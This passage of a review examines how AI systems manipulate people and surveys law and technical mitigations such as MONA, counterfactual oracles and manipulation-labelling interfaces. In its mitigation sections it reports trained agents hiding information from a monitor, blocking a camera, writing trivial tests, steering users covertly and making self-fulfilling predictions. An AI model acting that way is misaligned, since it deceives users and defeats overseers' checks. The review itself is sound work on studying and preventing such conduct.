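Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The health app's guilt trip doesn't fit this scheme. They define coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, but a user who resents the guilt trip and goes running anyway could have stayed at home. So either manipulation can be open, or some objectionable influence is neither manipulation nor coercion.

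Covertness is hard to measure. Asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what people have to know about an influence for it not to count as covert. For example, a user can read every argument an assistant makes and still not know why the assistant is making them.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes kinds of influence by how they work. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way that weakens the person's control over their decision or makes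 the decision worse. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs. These definitions depend on what an output is likely to do, so they don't require intent. Akbulut and colleagues later built on this work for their trials, but their definition requires intent.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome. An AI could rationally persuade someone to eat more healthily, giving excellent reasons, and that person could still go on to develop an eating disorder. Conversely, the health app could make its user fitter but treat them badly in the process. Many philosophers regard manipulation as wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

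Whether the app treats its user badly depends on whether guilt is appropriate. Influence can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter it by arousing an emotion that conflicts with their considered judgment. If the user had sensibly decided to rest a sore knee, guilt would counter their reason. But El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. If the user had promised to run with a friend, some guilt would be appropriate. They concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, because many conversations combine appeals to reason with influence that bypasses or counters it. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

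The assistant's influence seems acceptable, since it gives true and relevant reasons. However, the same paper lists cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. Jurors can allow for the same selectiveness in a lawyer's closing speech because they know which side the lawyer is on, but the user has no such warning about the assistant.

These definitions were written for text and fit the car less well. When the car moves over, it leaves the driver less room, which is a real reason to slow down. But if the car did not intend to change lanes and moved only to make the driver think it would, it would be misrepresenting its plans.

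### Hidden influence and its critics

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The person's not knowing about the influence is central to this definition. Their *Online Manipulation*, from the same year, includes advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers among its troubling cases.

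The assistant's influence is covert, but whether it exploits a weakness is less clear, unless trusting an adviser counts as one. Some recent work emphasizes the hidden aim instead. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covertly pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it in much the same way. By that standard, the assistant is manipulative even if everything it says is true, but it would stop being manipulative if it told the user which method it was going to argue for and why.

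The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be covert, an objection El-Sayed and colleagues note. A guilt trip is a counterexample, because people often know what is happening to them. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, which means roughly that the influencer wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the method gives the other person good reasons. An app that used guilt only because it led to more runs would be manipulative on this view. The assistant is a harder case, because it gives real reasons but would have argued for the other method just as readily.

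Covertness may still be a useful warning sign. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, expect more covertness to mean more manipulation on average, but warn that relying on it can backfire. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, contrasts giving people reasons they can inspect and reject with deceiving them. Requiring deception would narrow the definition of manipulation, but it would also exclude the health app as long as the app told no lies.

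### Whether the person would endorse it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. One possible test is therefore to tell the person everything relevant about the influence and ask whether they approve. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for recommender systems. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of a change it has caused.

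A driver who learned why the car had moved over would probably approve if there was a hazard ahead, but might not if the car did it only to get in front. A health app user's approval is less stable. They might ask for strict reminders on Sunday, resent them on Tuesday evening and be grateful after the run. With the assistant, approval depends on what the user is judging. An analyst might be happy with the method they chose but still object that nobody told them about the coin flip.

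A trial could partly measure this by telling a second group of analysts about the coin flip from the start. If the agent's effect on their choices was 20 percentage points instead of 72, the other 52 points would have depended on people not knowing. But people don't necessarily endorse influence that still affects them when they know about it. For example, the writers who were warned about their biased autocomplete tool may have been unable to resist it.

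An influence can also cause people to approve of it. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, an AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences on them. The models were simple, but the video viewer's approval of the new taste may also be a product of the influence. Asking people for their approval beforehand avoids this problem, but the piano student could then reject Bach based on their old taste.

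If people would reject an influence once they understood it, there is a strong case against it. Their approval is weaker evidence, because the influence may have partly produced it. Someone also has to ask people what they think of the influence, and a company that earns money from the time they spend on its platform has little reason to find out that they wish they had spent less.

### Ascribing intent without settling whether an AI has a mind

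Several of these tests depend on what a system is trying to do. One can apply them without asking whether an AI has a mind by looking for intent elsewhere. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists three places to look: the intentions of the designer or user, the product's purpose, and the system's foreseeable effects. It acknowledges that finding intent this way is harder when a system acts independently of its designer.

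Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intent by the role an outcome plays in the choice of action. An agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, someone waters plants to make them grow, and wouldn't bother if the plants were certain to grow anyway. Leaving out a refinement for random circumstances, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

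$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi}}\big]$$

and this isn't true of any smaller set of outcomes within $Y$. $U$ is the agent's reward. The right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if $Y$ still turned out as it does under $\pi$.

In the earlier speed example, the car scored −0.35 by slowing the driver to about 27.1. If the driver were certain to slow to that speed anyway, the car could stay in its lane and score −0.01, which is better than −0.35, so the car intends the driver to slow down. The car doesn't intend the driver's loss of 16.6, because if the driver were certain to suffer that loss but kept driving at 30, staying in the lane would score −9, which is worse than −0.35. By this definition, a system doesn't intend harm that it foresees but gains nothing from, though the law sometimes treats nearly certain side effects as intended.

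The inequality can only be used if we know the agent's reward and its picture of the world. Ward and colleagues give a second version that needs only behaviour. It tests whether the system acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, but stopped when the user had already said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. So it intended to get the user to say "banana" and not "apple". The same test would work on the assistant. If it stopped arguing on hearing that the user had already chosen its method, it probably intended to win the user over.

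The two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every change, but real models only approximate this. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. It is more likely that naming the explosive in the added sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm, so the sentence did more than fix the one outcome it was meant to fix.

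Intent also can't distinguish good influence from bad. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender can keep someone watching either by matching their taste or by showing addictive videos. Under either policy, the recommender earns full reward and intends the person to watch.

Deception is narrower than manipulation. According to Carroll and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that it involves intending to make someone believe something that the deceiver believes to be false. In 2023, Ward and three colleagues used causal models to define deception in a similar way. Roughly, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other to believe the claim, the claim is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. Someone can deceive in this way with true statements, for example by listing real plane crashes to stop a friend from flying.

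The last condition is a problem for trained systems. Suppose training rewards a chatbot for telling customers that an unsafe product is safe, and the chatbot comes to treat the product as safe in all its reasoning. Customers end up with a false belief, but the chatbot hasn't deceived them under this condition, because it believes what it says.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act makes it illegal to market, deploy or use a manipulative AI system if it meets all of the following conditions. The system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" what a person or group does, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". This must lead people to take a decision "that they would not have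 otherwise taken", and it must cause somebody "significant harm" or be "reasonably likely" to.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That month, the Commission published its interpretation in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* that the guidance is not binding, but expects authorities and courts to give it weight. Further prohibitions, which the guidelines don't cover, start on 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

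The article combines two of the tests, damage to decision-making and harm. It does not require anyone to intend the distortion. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only where the system was meant to change behaviour. Later amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the article to systems that have the effect of changing behaviour without being meant to.

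The European Commission interprets the word "purposefully", which seems to require intent, as describing what a technique objectively aims to do, so a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback can be covered even if no human wanted it to. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" isn't covered, provided the company took suitable precautions. Deciding what is incidental may raise much the same question as the causal definition of intent, namely whether the system would have acted differently if the effect had been guaranteed.

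The banned techniques are typically covert, but they don't have to be, because the prohibition also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. Informed consent matters too. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language isn't manipulative if it discloses them and users freely agree.

The harm condition would exclude most versions of the three cases. A car that really needs the gap leaves the driver able to see what is happening, and even a bluff would probably have to risk a crash to meet the condition. For the health app, two of the European Commission's examples suggest where the line is. A well-being chatbot breaks the law if it exploits users' vulnerabilities so that they exercise without rest or water and are likely to suffer serious harm such as a heart attack. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop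 smoking does not break it, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Ordinary guilt about a missed run is much closer to the second example.

The assistant does worse on openness, since under the guidance persuasion should include an explanation of the system's objectives. EU courts have held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. But a choice between two defensible methods will rarely cause significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) would seldom apply. If the assistant were selling something, EU consumer law might still apply, because it doesn't require significant harm.

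## Methods for limiting influence

A law against manipulation works only if someone can recognise manipulation. Designers have also tried to reduce systems' incentives to influence people, without having to list which influences are wrong. Other methods help people resist influence, or rely on the rules developers write for their models.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by steering. The paper gives political beliefs as a likely example. In its method, the designer marks the delicate variable and trains the system as though the system's actions had no effect on that variable.

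Suppose a recommender chooses posts, $A$. The posts affect how entertained the user is, $S$, and also the user's opinions, $Z$. Both affect clicks, $R$:

$$A \to S \to R \qquad\qquad A \to Z \to R$$

Ordinary training rewards both paths. A path-specific objective cuts the arrow from $A$ to $Z$ when it calculates the reward, and fills in the opinions the user would have had after some default action $\bar{a}$:

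$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}\big]$$

Apart from a constant, this is Pearl's direct effect. No path now runs from the posts through opinions to the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to control opinions. In the real world, though, the posts still affect opinions.

The corridor robot shows the difference this makes. With ordinary training, advancing is worth 0.84, waiting 0.05, and bluffing with a flashing light 0.40. If waiting is the default, the new objective values each action as if the person yields one time in ten whatever the robot does. The bluff is then worth 0.05, the same as waiting, so the robot has no reason to try it. Advancing falls to 0.28 but remains the best option, so the robot still advances, and people still yield 80% of the time.

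Farquhar and colleagues give an example of an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent would push them into a river to get past. If the objective fixes the person's position as "on the path", the agent calculates no reward for the short way and goes round. However, if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. The objective removes the agent's incentive to push people into the river but doesn't motivate it to prevent them from falling in.

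As with the courteous car, the results depend heavily on the baseline. The most principled choice is to simulate how the delicate variable would develop under a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how people usually change, or hold the variable at its present value, which works if people would have changed little anyway. The baseline must not depend on the action being judged, or the incentive to influence the variable returns. Experiments alone can't measure these effects over more than one step, so the method also needs a simulator or further assumptions.

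The researchers tried all three baselines on Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender. Each slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. The method is therefore safe only where side effects are harmless. For some users, the most interesting content may also be radicalising, and a recommender with no incentive to change their views could radicalise them anyway.

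### Penalties on preference shift

A penalty makes the system pay for changing people. In the recommender simulations that Carroll and colleagues ran, the penalised objective scores each choice three times:

$$\hat{r}(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat{r}(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat{r}(u_t^{rnd})$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's current taste, $u_0$ is the taste they had at the start, and $u_t^{rnd}$ is the taste they would have developed with random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two comparison tastes count. With equal weights, leaving the video viewer's taste alone scores $24 + 24 + 24 = 72$, and shifting it scores $31 + 7 + 7 = 45$.

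The penalty cut long-run engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company paid by engagement would have to accept voluntarily or under regulation.

Because a real platform also can't see its users' tastes, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen, and used it to train and judge recommenders. The penalised recommender trained this way had a true combined score of 15.5, close to the 16.1 possible with full knowledge of the users. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.2 when the true score was 3.4. A platform relying on such a model could seriously underestimate how much harm its existing recommender does.

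The baseline is debatable here too. The ideal one is the taste people would develop if they could take in all the available content themselves, but nobody can observe that. A random feed is a possible substitute, but it would shape tastes in its own way. The penalty also applies equally to the video viewer and the piano student, so it discourages a taste for Bach as well.

### Short horizons with a far-sighted judge

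Short-horizon training removes the incentive for slow influence but not for influence that pays at once, such as clickbait, and the system may be poor at tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to restore the planning without restoring the incentive. The system still optimises one step at a time, but the reward for that step has two parts:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

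The first part, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome.

For the video viewer, the first taste-shifting video scores 4 and an ordinary one scores 6, so the service would choose the taste-shifting video only if the overseer's estimate for it were more than 2 points higher. An overseer could give that bonus to the piano teacher's Bach but not to the video service, whereas the penalty could not distinguish between the two.

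In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write test cases that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. In the other two experiments, ordinary training led one agent to encode a loan applicant's nationality to get it past a monitor, and another to block the camera that was supposed to limit its score. MONA prevented both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the camera result and began testing learned approval signals.

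Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to control the approval it currently gets from its overseer, for example by making a rater think that an action will turn out well. A chatbot would have no reason to build someone's trust over three conversations for a benefit in the fourth, but it could still flatter them in a single reply. Multi-step tricks can also return if the overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may reduce performance and they considered the present risks limited.

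### Counterfactual oracles

Predictions can influence the events they describe. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI made the same prediction every round about whether people would take one box or two. When that prediction was two, its accuracy rose because people changed their behaviour, even though the AI had learned nothing.

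An AI rewarded for accuracy could exploit this by choosing predictions that make themselves true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to prevent it. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Most of the time, people read this oracle's answer and it gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the prediction automatically:

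$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

$I_E$ is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the quantity being predicted, $o$ is the answer, and $S$ is a score such as $-(F-o)^2$, which is highest on average when $o$ is the expected value of $F$. Because the score counts only when the answer is hidden, the oracle does best by reporting the value it expects $F$ to have if nobody reads its answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains why rewarding an AI system only for answers that no one reads removes its incentive to influence readers. An unread answer can't affect the world, and when people do read an answer, nothing they do in response affects the reward.

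In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 without publication, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true after publication, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. Rewarding an oracle for the accuracy of its published predictions would therefore favor a prediction of 10.5, which would raise the profit to that figure.

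People who ask for a warning may want an answer that stops being true once they act on it. A city asking about next month's floods, for example, needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risks in general. It also describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model the AI plans with, so no real answer has to be withheld.

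The questions have to be ones that a machine can score. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. When the answer is hidden, nobody can put the question to a second oracle either, because the first would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the premise is false as soon as someone reads the answer. A founder who asks whether a start-up will succeed wants a forecast that accounts for investors having seen it. But several forecasts, say 10%, 80% and 90%, may each be accurate if announced, so an oracle that picks one also determines the start-up's chance of success.

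Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of values, $C$, chosen by a fixed rule. If $f(C')$ is the probability of success after the oracle announces the set $C'$, the answer is the smallest $C$ for which

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

The outcome stays within the set however readers narrow it down. In simple cases, the set is a range from what would happen with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the company above, that would be 6 to 10.5, if people respond to ranges much as they do to single figures. The oracle no longer has a choice to exploit, but an investor learns less from a range. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to each possible answer, and an error in those estimates would change the range.

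*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor without feedback from the consequences of its answers. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, which records most text as someone's claim rather than as fact. A separate check withholds any answer that the predictor predicts would cause too much harm. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and that training does not favour such errors. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and an honest prediction could still start a run on a bank. The paper also gives requirements for labelling the data but no finished method for doing so.

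### Objectives that protect a person's capacity to act

An AI could also aim to leave people able to do whatever they choose. Researchers measure this capacity as empowerment, the most information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_H)} I(a_H;\, s' \mid s)$$

$I$ is the mutual information described earlier, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. Someone facing four doors to four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. Locking two of the doors reduces it to 1 bit, and locking three reduces it to zero.

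Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, proposed assistants that increase a person's empowerment, and tested an approximation that takes less computation with people controlling a simulated vehicle. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a way to estimate empowerment in larger problems. Such an assistant doesn't need to work out what the person wants, so it can't get that wrong.

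People don't always want more options. Someone who has given up smoking may ask an assistant to keep cigarettes out of the house, which lowers their empowerment by removing an option. An assistant that kept reopening settled plans would be a nuisance.

Empowerment is also a poor measure of persuasion. If an assistant talks someone into always taking the first door, the other three still open and the score is still 2 bits. Using the person's actual choices in the formula would reduce the score to zero, but it would also be zero for someone who had always wanted to take the first door.

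Mitelut and colleagues propose an objective that counts a person's goals separately from ordinary reward. Each goal $g_i$ has a value $f(g_i)$, which reflects both its contribution to the person's well-being and their ability to achieve it. For one person, the AI chooses the action that maximises

$$R(a) + \sum_i U_i(a)\, f(g_{i,t+1})$$

where $U_i$ is 1 if the action leaves goal $i$ at least as valuable as before, and a penalty factor $\zeta_i$ if it doesn't. The factor is meant to stop a large gain on one goal from justifying the loss of another.

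Suppose two goals are worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 12 and cut the other to 1. The plain total rises from 10 to 13. If the reduced goal's remaining value is multiplied by a penalty factor of −5, the total instead falls to $12 - 5 = 7$, so the AI rejects the action if ordinary reward is equal. But the formula as written fails when a goal's value drops to zero, because the penalty is then zero too. Raising the first goal to 12 and destroying the second gives a total of 12, which is higher than the 10 from leaving both alone. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of the loss would avoid this.

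The calculation would also be enormous, since it should include the future goals of everyone the action affects. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting with a check against basic human rights. They also tested a simpler safeguard in simulation, which let the AI use only the person's original values. The safeguard slowed the loss of options somewhat but didn't prevent it, because the AI's suggestions still changed how much the person valued each option.

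### Recording judgments and labelling tactics

People can also write down their own view before they see the AI's, but the evidence that this prevents influence is weak. Analysts who had already taken a side still often switched when Anthropic's agent opposed them, though a written record would at least have shown them which decisions had changed.

Warnings have a mixed record. They made no difference in the autocomplete experiments, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The interface described in that paper, published in October 2026, therefore gives much more specific information than a warning does.

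In the trial, 488 people in the US asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For 238 of them, the DISARM interface interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When someone clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained the hidden incentive it might serve.

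Everyone rated a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Without the labels, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, even though they had recorded their own view first. With the labels, they moved 3.3 points. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.0 without the labels. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's aim.

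This large effect suggests that warnings can work if they identify the tactic and the aim during the conversation. The trial tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so it can't show which part mattered. It also measured beliefs only once, immediately afterwards.

A bigger problem is that the labels came from a plan that an ordinary chatbot wouldn't supply. The study's chatbot had to choose a tactic and an incentive before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. When the researchers asked a language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

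Everyone in the trial talked to a manipulative chatbot, so a person who stopped believing chatbots altogether would have looked well protected. Adding a group with an honest chatbot and some mistaken labels would show whether the interface also discourages people from taking good advice. With current classifiers, mistaken labels would be common.

### Developers' written rules

Developers also write down how their models should treat people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) bases its guidance on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value, but OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations that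 instructions don't cover. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

Listing human agency as a separate value partly does what Mitelut and colleagues ask for. They would still object to making human intent the foundation, because an AI can change what people intend. The values can also conflict when several people are involved. For example, the analysts' agent was faithful to the researchers but not open with the analysts.

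A rule of this kind doesn't remove any incentive by itself, so testers have to check whether training has made the model follow it. Questions like those in *Value Leakage* are useful because testers can use them without defining manipulation, which they would have to do before searching whole conversations for it. The poor agreement in the DISARM study is a reason to check any automated count of manipulation against human judgments.

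Either kind of test could have missed the influence of the analysts' agent, which showed up only in a randomised trial. To check a rule about human agency, a developer would need to repeat such trials as its models changed.
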